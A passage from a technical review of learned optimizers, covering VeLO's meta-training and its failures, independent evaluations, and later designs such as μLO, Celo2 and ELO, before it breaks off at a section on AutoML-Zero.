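with $s$ ranging from 0.03 to 1.1. Each is a gradual switch from −1 to 1 around the point where a fraction $s$ of the run is over. For $s = 0.9$, the number rises from −0.76 at 80% of the run to 0.76 at the end. Meta-training used these switches to produce a schedule. On the networks that the team examined, VeLO's steps grow quickly at the start, shrink, grow slowly through much of the run and shrink again before the end. Designers of learning-rate schedules commonly use the first rise and the final decay, but the slow growth in between was new to Metz and colleagues. Step sizes also differed between tensors by up to six orders of magnitude.

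VeLO took 1.58 nanoseconds per weight per step on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, 46 times as long as SGD. The relative overhead depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. For PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights spread over 3,072 chips in each of two groups, the team estimated that VeLO would add 0.3 seconds to a 17.6-second step, or roughly 2%. The team never used VeLO on a model of this size. In its experiments, the overhead ranged from minimal to twice the training time. The team attributes most of the high-overhead cases to software that made every chip repeat the optimizer's work for the whole model.

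### Tasks for meta-training

No existing collection of training problems was large enough, so Metz and colleagues wrote a generator that randomly chooses a type of network, a dataset, a loss and the layer sizes. The types included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks for images, vision transformers, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct a picture), recurrent and transformer language models, and small learned optimizers. Nearly all the networks were tiny by current standards. The fully connected classifiers, for example, had at most four hidden layers of at most 128 units and classified images at most 32 pixels wide.

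The generator also had to avoid slow tasks, because step times varied by up to four orders of magnitude. Timing every candidate was impractical because compiling one could take a couple of minutes, even though the computation took only seconds. The researchers instead timed about 10,000 tasks and trained a separate network to predict a task's running time from its description. The generator then used these predictions to draw mostly fast tasks.

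VeLO's developers altered many of the training tasks to add variety, much as researchers flip or crop pictures to enlarge an image dataset. They call this task augmentation. One alteration multiplies the starting weights by a constant $c$ and makes the network divide them by $c$ before using them. The network's outputs stay the same, but with $c = 10$ the weights are ten times larger and their gradients ten times smaller, which changes the problem for the optimizer. Another delays the gradients by up to eight steps, as can happen on a poorly synchronized cluster. Others reduce the numerical precision or the batch size, or replace the exact gradient with a noisy estimate from evolution strategies (ES).

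### Four weeks of meta-training

The meta-loss was the training loss at the end of the run. Most earlier projects had used the average loss over the run, but Metz and colleagues found that targeting the final loss produced optimizers that reached lower losses. Because this meta-loss does not reward early progress, the training loss may stay flat or even rise for part of a run before it drops sharply near the declared end.

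The team estimated the meta-gradient with ES over full-length unrolls, so every estimate required complete training runs. PES would have allowed more frequent updates, but full runs were simpler, needed less communication between machines and made it easy to target the final loss.

Losses on different tasks are not comparable, since a language model may finish at 3 and an autoencoder at 0.01. The team therefore scaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging, and applied the average with Adam. This gives tasks equal influence whatever the scale of their losses, but meta-training no longer minimizes any well-defined meta-loss, and with noisy estimates an update can point in a harmful direction. The researchers report that the method nonetheless worked well and that rescaling losses by hand gave worse results.

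Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs around the world, most of them chips that Google had designed for running finished models and that were idle at the time. To save compute, the team started with small tasks and short runs and made the tasks harder in four phases:

1. For about 17 days, VeLO trained on the smallest tasks, in runs of 200 to 20,000 steps.
2. When results on the evaluation tasks suggested that VeLO was overfitting to such small tasks, the team switched to medium-sized ones.
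3. VeLO then began to diverge on some evaluation tasks, so the team went back to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks behind each update.
4. Because VeLO did poorly in long runs, the team raised the maximum length to 200,000 steps and added still larger tasks.

Metz and colleagues call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". They had the resources for only one full-scale run, so nobody knows how much a second run with the same budget would have differed. They put the total compute at about 4,000 TPU-months, but the TPUs spent most of that time on tiny networks, which use the chips inefficiently, so their matrix-multiplication units ran at less than 10% of capacity.

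### Results on small tasks

For the main comparison, the team designed VeLOdrome, a benchmark of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. They resemble the meta-training tasks but are more conventional, with standard combinations of networks and datasets. VeLO trained each network once, for 10,000 steps. The researchers then asked how many steps Adam would need to reach the same loss $L$:

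$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{N_{\text{Adam}}(L)}{10{,}000}$$

Adam ran for up to 300,000 steps with a range of learning rates, and $N_{\text{Adam}}(L)$ comes from the best of these runs. By this measure, VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks. It was more than 4 times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%.

A stronger baseline was NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum. For every task, the team tried 1,000 combinations of its settings, including the learning rate, both averaging constants, the weight decay and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly until the end of the run. VeLO's single run beat the best of the 1,000 on more than 85% of the tasks. For networks of this size, this is the paper's most impressive result, because the baseline had been tuned far more thoroughly than most users could manage.

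The comparison with Adam is less informative, because Adam had a fixed learning rate. VeLO shrinks its steps before the end of training, which reduces the effect of noise from small batches. An ordinary learning-rate schedule would have given Adam part of the same benefit. The speed-ups are also measured in steps, so they leave out VeLO's longer time per step.

The tables in the appendix give VeLO a lower median speed-up, 3.25 over tuned Adam and 2.18 over the best of Adam, RAdam (a variant with a more cautious start) and Adam with two kinds of decaying learning rate. The figure for tuned Adam is 3.25 rather than about 4 because the tables cover different tasks. Metz and colleagues do not state which tasks these are, but they appear to be the extended set of 109 described just before the tables. On the worst 5% of tasks in the tables, VeLO's speed-up is 0.03 or less, whereas on the original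 83 it was never below 1.

The 26 additional tasks include scene reconstruction from photographs, a type of image network absent from meta-training, problems whose gradients come from evolution strategies (ES), and the training of learned optimizers. VeLO did badly on some of the ES and learned-optimizer tasks. The table below compares VeLO with hand-designed optimizers that received different amounts of tuning. The "runs" column gives the number of runs tried per task, of which only the best counts.

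| Optimizer | Runs | Median speed-up over tuned Adam | Median speed-up over broader baseline | 5th percentile, over tuned Adam | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| NAdamW, best single setting | 1 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| NAdamW, list of ten settings | 10 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| NAdamW, full search | 1,000 | 2.70 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 0.35 |
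| All hand-designed optimizers | 1,315 | 4.27 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 0.28 |

The last column measures how many steps an optimizer needs relative to tuned Adam, by averaging the reciprocal of the speed-up, capped at 10 for any one task. VeLO was more than three times as fast as Adam on the typical task, but its score of 1.02 means that on average it needed about as many steps. Roughly the worst twentieth of the tasks accounts for half of that score. Where the speed-up was 0.03, VeLO had only reached a loss after 10,000 steps that Adam reaches in 300.

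For someone with time for a single run on a small, conventional network, VeLO was clearly the best choice in the table. With ten runs, the list of NAdamW settings was slower on the typical task but much less likely to fail badly. (The costs in the table leave out the unsuccessful runs, which for the full search means 999 out of 1,000.)

VeLOdrome was also not fully separate from development. During meta-training, the team monitored VeLO on a subset of the evaluation tasks and changed the procedure in response, as it did in the second and third phases. Metz and colleagues say they built up the full set to measure their own optimizers, adding tasks and never deleting any. They also warn that the choice of tasks could make any optimizer look strongest. The resulting bias is probably modest because no one adjusted VeLO's weights directly to these tasks, but tests on other people's problems are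 stronger evidence.

### Larger and unfamiliar tasks

The team took six such problems, called workloads, from a benchmark that MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, was preparing for training algorithms. They cover image classification, speech recognition, translation and the prediction of molecular properties, and use much larger networks than meta-training did. The baseline was Adam with a warm-up, a cosine schedule and 20 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay. VeLO matched or beat the best of the 20 in training loss on five workloads. On the sixth, a graph neural network for the molecule dataset OGBG, it ranked around the middle of the 20.

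These results held up less well in two further checks. VeLO did much worse than Adam on validation data for ResNet-50, one of the image networks, because it overfitted. VeLO also fell behind Adam when the team repeated the translation experiment with 100 combinations of Adam's settings instead of 20 and varied more of those settings. A learned optimizer's advantage over a baseline thus depends partly on how thoroughly researchers tune that baseline.

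VeLO also transferred to several types of problem absent from meta-training. In object detection, it reached a lower training loss than the usual SGD schedule. On a transformer with 200 million weights that plays 46 Atari games, it matched a tuned Adam. On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO reached a lower training loss in 46,000 steps than a tuned Adam did in 184,000, but it did worse than Adam on test data until the team limited the size of the gradients it received.

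Metz and colleagues devote a section to VeLO's failures, which they define strictly as any case where it is not comparable to a tuned baseline. One cause is model size. They trained vision transformers on a large collection of photographs and compared VeLO with an Adam setup that researchers had tuned by hand for more than a year. VeLO kept up on the smaller models but started to fall behind at 300 million weights and did notably worse on the largest model, ViT-H/14, which has 650 million.

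Language models were harder still. With 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the signals inside the network grew without limit. A small weight decay fixed this, but the team acknowledges that it gave VeLO a setting users may have to tune. VeLO then beat Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory, at small batch sizes but lost to it at very large ones. The team tried VeLO only once on a model with 8 billion weights. It remained unstable even with weight decay and made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. Only a few of the meta-training tasks used models with as many as 25 million weights, so this model was more than 300 times larger than almost anything VeLO had trained before.

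In another experiment, the team varied only the width of three kinds of network, training each for 10,000 steps with VeLO and with Adam at its best learning rate. VeLO kept a steady advantage on a transformer language model at all sizes, and a model with 10 million weights trained with VeLO did better than one with 100 million trained with Adam. On an autoencoder and an image classifier, Adam caught up as the networks grew and in some cases overtook VeLO.

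VeLO is also limited by run length. The crystal network improved faster with VeLO than with Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than Adam and worse than in its own shorter runs. The team works around this by adding up the gradients of several batches before each step, which keeps the number of steps within VeLO's range. In one test, this stabilized runs that otherwise became erratic.

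VeLO also has trouble continuing a finished run, because meta-training always started from random weights and stopped at the declared end. Training past that point makes $t/T$ larger than 1, which never happened in meta-training. The researchers compared four ways to continue on 620 tasks:

- Carrying on regardless gave the worst result of the four in 52% of cases, as the loss tended to drift upwards.
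- Restarting VeLO with an empty memory often caused a large jump in the loss, followed by a partial recovery.
- Keeping the memory but setting the step count back to zero was the best of the four in 25% of cases.
- Keeping the memory and raising the declared total was the best in 49%.

The last method did little damage, since a single uninterrupted run beat it in only 54% of cases. Switching to VeLO from another optimizer is a bigger problem. When the team trained a classifier with Adam and then switched to VeLO, the loss jumped immediately. It later fell below what Adam would have reached, but not as low as in a run that used VeLO from the start. People continue training in this way when they adapt an existing model to a new purpose, so the weakness affects a common use of optimizers.

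The last failure was in reinforcement learning, which the generator had left out. The task was to teach a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, VeLO trained the ant to walk but achieved a considerably lower reward than Adam with default settings. With gradients from ES, the ant stood in place. The researchers also used VeLO to train other learned optimizers, with mixed results.

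The team's explanation is that the tasks in all of these cases were very unlike those in meta-training, and the pattern is consistent with that. This explanation implies that VeLO's reliability on a new problem is hard to predict, because users have no simple way to measure how much their task differs from the ones the generator produced. In the team's experience, VeLO worked well on around 90 to 95% of the tasks they tried.

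### The independent evaluation

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO without its designers' involvement. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers in their default settings on four MLCommons workloads, including ImageNet, OGBG and a dataset from the advertising company Criteo.

The independent test followed a time-to-target protocol, which fixes the network and the data, sets a target score for each workload, and measures how long each optimizer takes to reach that score. This is close to what users care about, because it accounts for both the number of steps and the time each step takes. The VeLOdrome measure instead fixes the number of VeLO's steps and determines how long Adam would take to reach the same loss, so VeLO always runs for exactly the number of steps that the user declared.

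Rezk and colleagues drew three conclusions that they say contradict the original claims: VeLO has a critical setting that users must tune for each problem, it does not necessarily find better solutions than competing optimizers, and it does not reduce the training loss faster.

Rezk and colleagues varied the setting $T$, the declared number of steps, on Criteo and OGBG and found that VeLO's results depended on it. This is unsurprising given VeLO's design, particularly when optimizers are compared by how quickly they reach a target loss. Suppose that VeLO, with $T$ set to 100,000, reaches the target only in the last 5,000 steps. It then needs at least 95,000 steps, even if it would have reached the target within 50,000 steps with $T$ set to 50,000. The user therefore needs several runs to find the smallest $T$ that still reaches the target.

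The objection is correct, but it also applies to hand-designed optimizers. AdamW with a cosine schedule needs the total number of steps too, in addition to a learning rate and weight decay. Metz and colleagues write in the body of their paper that VeLO has no hyperparameters (settings the user must choose), but an appendix lists the number of steps as its only one. VeLO still has fewer settings than its rivals, but the evaluation undermines the stronger claim that users need not tune anything.

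VeLO did win some of the comparisons. Rezk and colleagues report that it had the lowest final training loss on OGBG and the lowest final validation loss on ImageNet. It also had the best speed score on validation performance when they measured by time. Overall, VeLO was one good optimizer among several, without the wide lead it had on VeLOdrome.

VeLO's win on OGBG is surprising because that was its weakest workload in its designers' own test, but the different baselines probably explain it. An optimizer that ranks in the middle of 20 combinations of Adam's settings may well beat five untuned optimizers. Using default settings should also have favoured VeLO overall, since its main claimed advantage is that it saves tuning, so its lack of a clear lead is stronger evidence against it. But the default settings may already suit such familiar workloads.

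With only four workloads, one unusual result can change an average considerably, so the evaluation can't establish how often VeLO wins on problems of this size. It also provides little evidence about the small tasks on which VeLO had its largest advantage, since all four workloads are larger than nearly everything in meta-training. It does show that speed-ups on VeLOdrome are a poor predictor of performance on established benchmarks, where a general-purpose optimizer would have to do well. Whether VeLO was worth the 4,000 TPU-months, the question in the paper's title, also depends on how many people use it.

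Metz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Later researchers accepted both the achievement and its limits. *Train Small, Generalize Large* (2024) describes VeLO's known limitations on new problems, despite its 4,000 TPU-months of training.

Janson, Thérien and colleagues, in *PyLO* (2026), call VeLO the best-performing publicly available learned optimizer but say it is "seldom used", which they attribute partly to practical obstacles. Google released VeLO for JAX, a software library that most researchers outside the company do not use, and the optimizer's steps were slow. Janson and colleagues rewrote it for PyTorch, the most widely used library, with special code for graphics processors. On a vision transformer with small batches, their version trained on 191 images per second, compared with about 50 for a plain PyTorch version, and its steps took less than half as long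 as those of the JAX version. Earlier measurements of VeLO's running time, including those from 2023, therefore partly reflect its software implementation.

Janson and colleagues also found that adding weight decay and a learning-rate schedule sometimes improves learned optimizers substantially. Users who want that improvement have to go back to choosing those settings themselves.

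## Small learned optimizers since 2024

Few groups could repeat VeLO's meta-training, which took about 2.9 million chip-hours and still produced an optimizer that failed on large models. More recent projects have kept meta-training to about a hundred GPU-hours or less and changed the optimizer's design. Many come from Eugene Belilovsky's group at Concordia University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

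### Adjusting updates to the width of a layer

VeLO performed poorly on networks whose layers were much wider (had many more units) than those in its meta-training. *μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a rule for scaling the updates.

In a layer with $n$ inputs, each about 1 in size, a unit multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and if the weights have variance $1/n$ the sum is about 1 for any $n$. The gradient of each weight is proportional to its input, so the optimizer's changes tend to push the sum in the same direction instead of canceling. If each weight moves by 0.001, the sum moves by about 0.13 in a layer with 128 inputs but by about 8 in a layer with 8,192. A step size that suits the narrow layer can therefore make the wide one diverge.

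The maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, removes this dependence on width while making sure that every layer still learns. It has three rules, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer:

- Weights in the input and hidden layers start with variance $1/n$.
- Weights in the output layer start with variance 1, and the network divides that layer's result by $n$.
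- The optimizer divides its updates to hidden layers by $n$.

Engineers already use μP with Adam, so that they can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and keep it for a wide one. Thérien and colleagues saw that a learned optimizer has a similar problem, because meta-training on narrow networks fixes its step sizes. In their version, the update to a weight in a hidden layer is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{1}{n}\,\alpha_W\,\lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

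The optimizer's small network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$ for each weight. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.001, and $\alpha_W$ is the step size that VeLO's LSTM sets for each tensor. Thérien and colleagues also used a simpler optimizer without the LSTM, for which $\alpha_W$ is always 1. They prove that the rules satisfy μP's conditions for both designs, assuming that the weights become aligned with the layer's inputs during training.

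They meta-trained each optimizer with and without μP, using the same compute and inner tasks, which were image classifiers of widths 128, 512 and 1,024 trained for 1,000 steps. Meta-training the simpler optimizer took about 100 GPU-hours. They then tested all the optimizers on 32 networks of various widths, including vision transformers and language models, for 5,000 steps. The table gives each optimizer's average rank by training loss over five types of task, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

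| Optimizer | Average rank, width 2,048 | Average rank, largest widths |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learned optimizer with μP | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| VeLO design with μP | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Adam with μP | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Simple learned optimizer without μP | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| VeLO design without μP | 6.0 | 5.8 |

μP clearly helps learned optimizers, since the versions without it often diverged on wide networks. It is less certain that the versions with μP outperform hand-designed optimizers. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings per task for each hand-designed optimizer, but only at width 1,024. AdamW's best learning rate changes with width, so its settings were probably unsuitable for the largest networks, and Adam with μP is the fairer baseline at those widths. The team acknowledges that it lacked the resources to tune AdamW at every width. Three of the five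 task types also used the same kind of image classifier as meta-training. On the widest language model and vision transformer, the learned optimizers beat or nearly matched the best hand-designed one.

The theory behind μP covers only width, but the learned optimizers with μP also did better on deeper networks and in longer runs. When the team raised the number of layers from 3 to 16, the optimizers with μP trained stably, while the simple optimizer without μP diverged at once on the deep image classifier. In runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times as many as in meta-training, the versions with μP kept reducing the loss on all three test networks. The best version without μP made no progress on one network, became unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third. Thérien and colleagues suspect that μP helps here because it keeps the signals inside the network stable, but they have not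 confirmed this.

The "VeLO design" in these tests was meta-trained on only a small budget. Google's original VeLO is a stronger baseline. Thérien and colleagues report in their presentation slides that their optimizers beat it on wide versions of the meta-training tasks but lose to it on other kinds of task.

### Celo and the learned schedule

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) simplified VeLO's design and cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours. In Celo, a small network computes the change to each weight. At each step, an LSTM uses the training loss and the progress of the run to produce a single number that multiplies all the changes, so it acts as a learning-rate schedule.

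The researchers first meta-trained the small network, then froze it and meta-trained the LSTM. With few inner tasks, this transferred better than training both together. They also randomly rescaled the inner network's weights, as VeLO did. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers, including tuned versions of Adam, on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks.

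Celo did not work on large models, however. In *Celo2* (February 2026), Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky attribute this to the learned schedule, so they returned the choice of step size to the user.

### How Celo2 computes an update

At each step, Celo2 does the following for every weight matrix:

1. It updates its running averages. For each weight these are three averages of the gradient, reaching back roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and one of its square. For each row and column of the matrix, Celo2 also keeps averages of the squared gradients.
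2. It combines these averages with the gradient and the weight itself into a list of inputs for each weight, and scales each input to a typical size of 1 across the matrix.
3. A network with two hidden layers of eight units turns the inputs for each weight into one number, the proposed change. This is the only part that meta-training produces.
4. It orthogonalizes the matrix of proposed changes, as described below.
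5. It divides the result by its root mean square, so that a typical entry has size 1.
6. It multiplies the result by the user's learning rate $\eta$, subtracts it from the weights and applies AdamW's weight decay.

In the language-model tests, AdamW trains the embeddings (the table that turns words into lists of numbers) and small tensors such as biases. Celo2's network receives neither the training loss nor the progress of the run, both of which VeLO used to set its own schedule. The fifth step removes the overall size of the proposed change, so the network can influence only its direction.

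The fourth step comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A matrix of changes $M$ alters a layer's response to some input patterns more than to others. The singular value decomposition $M = U S V^\top$ separates these patterns. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input patterns, the columns of $U$ are the matching output patterns, and the diagonal of $S$ contains the singular values, which measure the strength of each response. In ordinary training a few singular values are often much larger than the rest, so the layer learns mainly along a few patterns. Muon replaces all the singular values with numbers close to 1, which leaves approximately $U V^\top$, so rare patterns affect the update about as much as common ones.

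Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow. The Newton–Schulz method needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. It divides $M$ by its overall size to get $X_0$ and then repeats

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$

five times, with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each round leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns every singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. A singular value of 0.01 grows to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400 and 1.093 before ending at 0.70, while one of 0.9 ends at 0.68. The two differed by a factor of 90 at the start and are almost equal after five rounds. They don't reach exactly 1, but Celo2 rescales the matrix afterwards anyway.

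Muon applies this procedure to the momentum, whereas Celo2 applies it to the output of its learned network.

### From 8×8 images to GPT-3 XL

The inner tasks for Celo2 were four simple image classifiers, one each for handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and house numbers. The researchers shrank all the images to 8×8 pixels. They ran each inner task for 100 to 2,000 steps and estimated meta-gradients with PES on 50-step segments. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

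They then trained language models with 30 million, 124 million (the size of GPT-2) and 1.3 billion weights (GPT-3 XL). According to *Celo2*, the optimizer remained stable at every size and outperformed AdamW and VeLO on the largest model, which was about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps and beat AdamW. On three Atari games it performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

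The strength of these results depends on how each optimizer was tuned. For the language models, the team tried seven learning rates and three values of weight decay for Celo2. For AdamW, it started from search ranges and values that other researchers had found with more compute, including 13 learning rates for the smallest model. It then tried more values of weight decay. On ImageNet, the team used the same range of learning rates and a weight decay of 0.1 for both Celo2 and AdamW. VeLO ran without tuning, as its designers intended.

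AdamW thus had at least as large a budget as Celo2, but two details may have hurt its results. For the language models, its average of squared gradients used $\beta_2 = 0.999$, although Moudgil's team describes 0.95 as the standard choice for recent models and uses it in Celo2. On all three Atari games, AdamW did best at a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the stated range, so a higher rate might have worked better.

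Users of Celo2 also have to tune the learning rate, which VeLO set automatically. The chosen rate fell from 0.000464 on the smallest language model to 0.00002 on the largest, a factor of 23. Each Celo2 step takes about 1.3 times as long as an Adam step because of the orthogonalization. Like VeLO, Celo2 stores twice as many averages per weight as Adam.

### Longer runs and an expert to imitate

Celo2's inner runs lasted at most 2,000 steps, far fewer than training runs on large models. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues introduced a meta-training method called ELO ("efficient long-horizon"), which changes how the optimizer's network learns but keeps the optimizer's design the same.

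The first change is a resume buffer, a store of partly trained inner networks. Meta-training normally begins each unroll from random weights, so much of its compute goes to early steps that the optimizer already handles well. ELO instead continues four out of five unrolls from a saved state, chosen from parts of training where the optimizer performs poorly. In one experiment, no single unroll exceeded 2,000 steps, but chained unrolls reached as far as step 5,153 when the method resumed 10% of the time and step 91,221 when it resumed 90% of the time. The buffer also saves the running totals that PES needs, and Huang and colleagues prove that resuming then adds no bias. Like the original proof for PES, theirs assumes that the optimizer's parameters are fixed, but in practice a saved state comes from an older version of the optimizer.

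ELO also trains the learned optimizer to imitate an expert, a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam or Muon. At each step, it compares the learned update with the one the expert would make and separately penalizes differences in direction (weight 0.7) and size (weight 0.3). Early in meta-training, this penalty is the only learning signal.

Without the expert, the resume buffer made meta-training unstable, because an optimizer that has not yet learned to make sensible updates goes further astray in a long run. Imitating the expert without the buffer helped considerably, and combining the two worked best. The best expert was Adam for the simple optimizer that Thérien and colleagues also used, and Muon for Celo2, probably because Celo2 already contains Muon's orthogonalization.

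The table shows ImageNet accuracy after 50,000 steps, averaged over three runs. The researchers tuned the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation for every optimizer.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

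ELO greatly improved the simple optimizer, especially on the vision transformer, but improved Celo2 by at most about half a percentage point. It also increased Celo2's meta-training time from 5.2 to 6.4 hours on an H100 GPU.

Huang and colleagues compared Celo2 with ELO against AdamW and Muon on language models, trying seven learning rates for each. Celo2 with ELO had the lowest loss at 30 million and 124 million weights, while Muon had the lowest at 1.3 billion.

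Huang and colleagues also used the two smaller models to develop ELO. They chose the expert by the loss on the 30-million-weight model and the final resume rate by the loss on the 124-million-weight one, which may have favoured ELO slightly at those sizes. ELO did worse than Muon on the only language model not used for these choices, though size may well be the main reason. Huang and colleagues observe that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest adding μP, which neither Celo2 nor ELO uses.

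### Recombining old gradients

The optimizer that Choi and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea presented in October 2026 is restricted in a different way. Celo2's network can propose any change to each weight, but theirs can only mix gradients from the past. It divides the weights into groups of at most 256 and stores averages of each group's gradients over separate periods, such as the latest step, the two before it and the four before those. Because the periods double in length, 17 averages are enough to cover 131,071 steps. The network then chooses one coefficient $\alpha_h$ for each stored average $S_h$, and the update is

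$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

Because the weights in a group share coefficients, the network doesn't have to run for each one and can be much larger than Celo2's. But the stored averages take up 301 megabytes of memory for the small BERT model, compared with 35 for Adam.

The gain on BERT depended on the long history. When the history covered only the last 63 steps, the optimizer's validation loss rose from 3.463 to 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. Adam had otherwise trained the first and last layers. When the learned optimizer trained those layers too, its loss was higher than Adam's on both language models, at 3.889 versus 3.815 on BERT and 4.299 versus 4.268 on GPT.

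Both models had only two layers of width 128, so these tests are weak evidence about large language models. They do suggest that embeddings and output layers need different treatment from the rest of the network. Muon's designers made the same division by hand, and Celo2 copies it.

### How much of the gain is learned

Celo2-base is a version of Celo2 in which the learned network updates all the weights, without orthogonalization or AdamW. It trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 stably, so those hand-designed parts are not needed for stability at that size. However, orthogonalization lowered the loss even when the researchers added it only after meta-training, and using AdamW for the small tensors lowered it further. The results were better still when both parts were present during meta-training.

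The researchers' own choices also mattered within Celo2-base, as their tests on the 30-million-weight language model show:

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Squared gradients averaged with 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 3.893 |
| No scaling of the network's output | 3.961 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| No random rescaling of inner tasks | 4.417 |

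Networks with 16 or 32 units per layer also did slightly worse than the standard eight. The team chose these settings by their effect on a language model, so Celo2's design was somewhat tuned to language, even though its network was trained only on images.

Comparing Celo2 with AdamW can't separate the effect of the learned network from that of orthogonalization, which AdamW lacks. Muon is a better baseline because it also orthogonalizes its updates. On the 124-million-weight GPT-2, *Celo2* tests a variant that differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the learned proposal instead of plain momentum. The variant reached a loss of 3.35588 and Muon 3.35636, after the team had tried seven learning rates for the variant and ten for Muon. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Standard Celo2, which takes larger steps relative to AdamW's, reached 3.36785, slightly worse than Muon.

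In that experiment, the learned network therefore contributed almost nothing beyond momentum. Still, a few hours of meta-training on tiny images produced a rule as good as momentum for language models, which is notable. But the network's inputs include three kinds of momentum, which made this much easier. If the network passed one of them through unchanged, Celo2 would be nearly identical to Muon.

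Celo2 with ELO beat Muon on the two smaller language models, which is the best evidence for a real learned gain. Both optimizers orthogonalize their updates, so the advantage probably comes from something the network learned that Muon, its expert, lacks. Celo2 with ELO did not beat Muon at 1.3 billion weights.

Huang and colleagues' results support Celo2's advantage over AdamW on vision transformers, though the two optimizers performed equally well on ResNet-50. Belilovsky is the senior author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication. Choi and colleagues belong to a separate group, but they compared their optimizer only with Adam and two forms of SGD. The largest model in the Celo2 and ELO experiments has 1.3 billion weights, about a sixth as many as the language model on which VeLO became unstable.

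## AutoML-Zero and the rediscovery of known methods

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms, including the model, its starting weights and the rule for changing them, using little more than school mathematics. The learned optimizers described so far receive gradients as input and train networks that people designed, but this search was given neither gradients nor a network.

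### Programs with three functions

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a short program with three functions, called Setup, Predict and Learn. They share a small memory of numbered scalars, vectors and matrices (s1, v1, m1 and so on), and each instruction reads from this memory and writes to it. Real and colleagues score a program on a task as follows:

1. They set the whole memory to zero and run Setup once.
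2. For each training example, they put the features in v0 and run Predict. Whatever is then in s1 counts as the prediction.
3. They put the correct answer in s0 and run Learn.
4. After training, they run Predict alone on validation examples and measure how good the predictions are.

The program's score is the median over several tasks. Because the memory persists from one example to the next, numbers that Learn writes can serve as weights. Linear regression with gradient descent, for example, needs only six instructions:

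```
Setup:
    s3 = 0.01            # learning rate
Predict:
    s1 = dot(v1, v0)     # weights times features
Learn:
    s2 = s0 - s1         # error
    s2 = s3 * s2
    v2 = s2 * v0         # change to the weights
    v1 = v1 + v2
```

The team chose 65 operations that a student might learn in school before calculus, covering arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors, matrices, averages and random numbers. None of them takes derivatives, so a program can use gradient descent only if the search happens to find instructions that compute the gradient.

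### How the search works

The search method is regularized evolution. Each processor core keeps its own population of 100 to 1,000 programs. The core repeatedly removes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, copies the best of the ten, usually mutates the copy, and adds it to the population. Every program is eventually removed, however high its score, so an early winner can influence the rest of the search only through its descendants.

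There are three kinds of mutation. The first inserts or removes one instruction, with removal twice as likely so that programs don't grow needlessly. The second replaces all the instructions in one of the three functions with random ones. The third changes one detail of an instruction, such as the memory address it reads or the value of a constant.

Good programs are so rare that the search has to test enormous numbers of them. Real and colleagues reached 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core with several measures:

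- They used small proxy tasks. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers, which they compressed to between 8 and 256 with a random matrix.
- They detected duplicates. Many mutations have no effect, for instance because they write to an address that no other instruction reads. The search runs each new program for 10 training and 10 validation steps, turns its 20 predictions into a fingerprint, and reuses the old score if it has seen the fingerprint before. This made the search four times as fast.
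- They stopped the evaluation of a program early if its accuracy fell short of roughly the best quarter of the population, for a further factor of five.

The cores also exchanged programs through a central server. To add variety, half of them worked on handwritten digits instead of photographs. In a simplified version of the search with 1,000 cores, no run found a program better than a plain neural network until the team added duplicate detection. With all the improvements, 53% of runs found one. That share fell to 10% with 100 cores and to zero with 10 cores.

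### Linear problems and teacher networks

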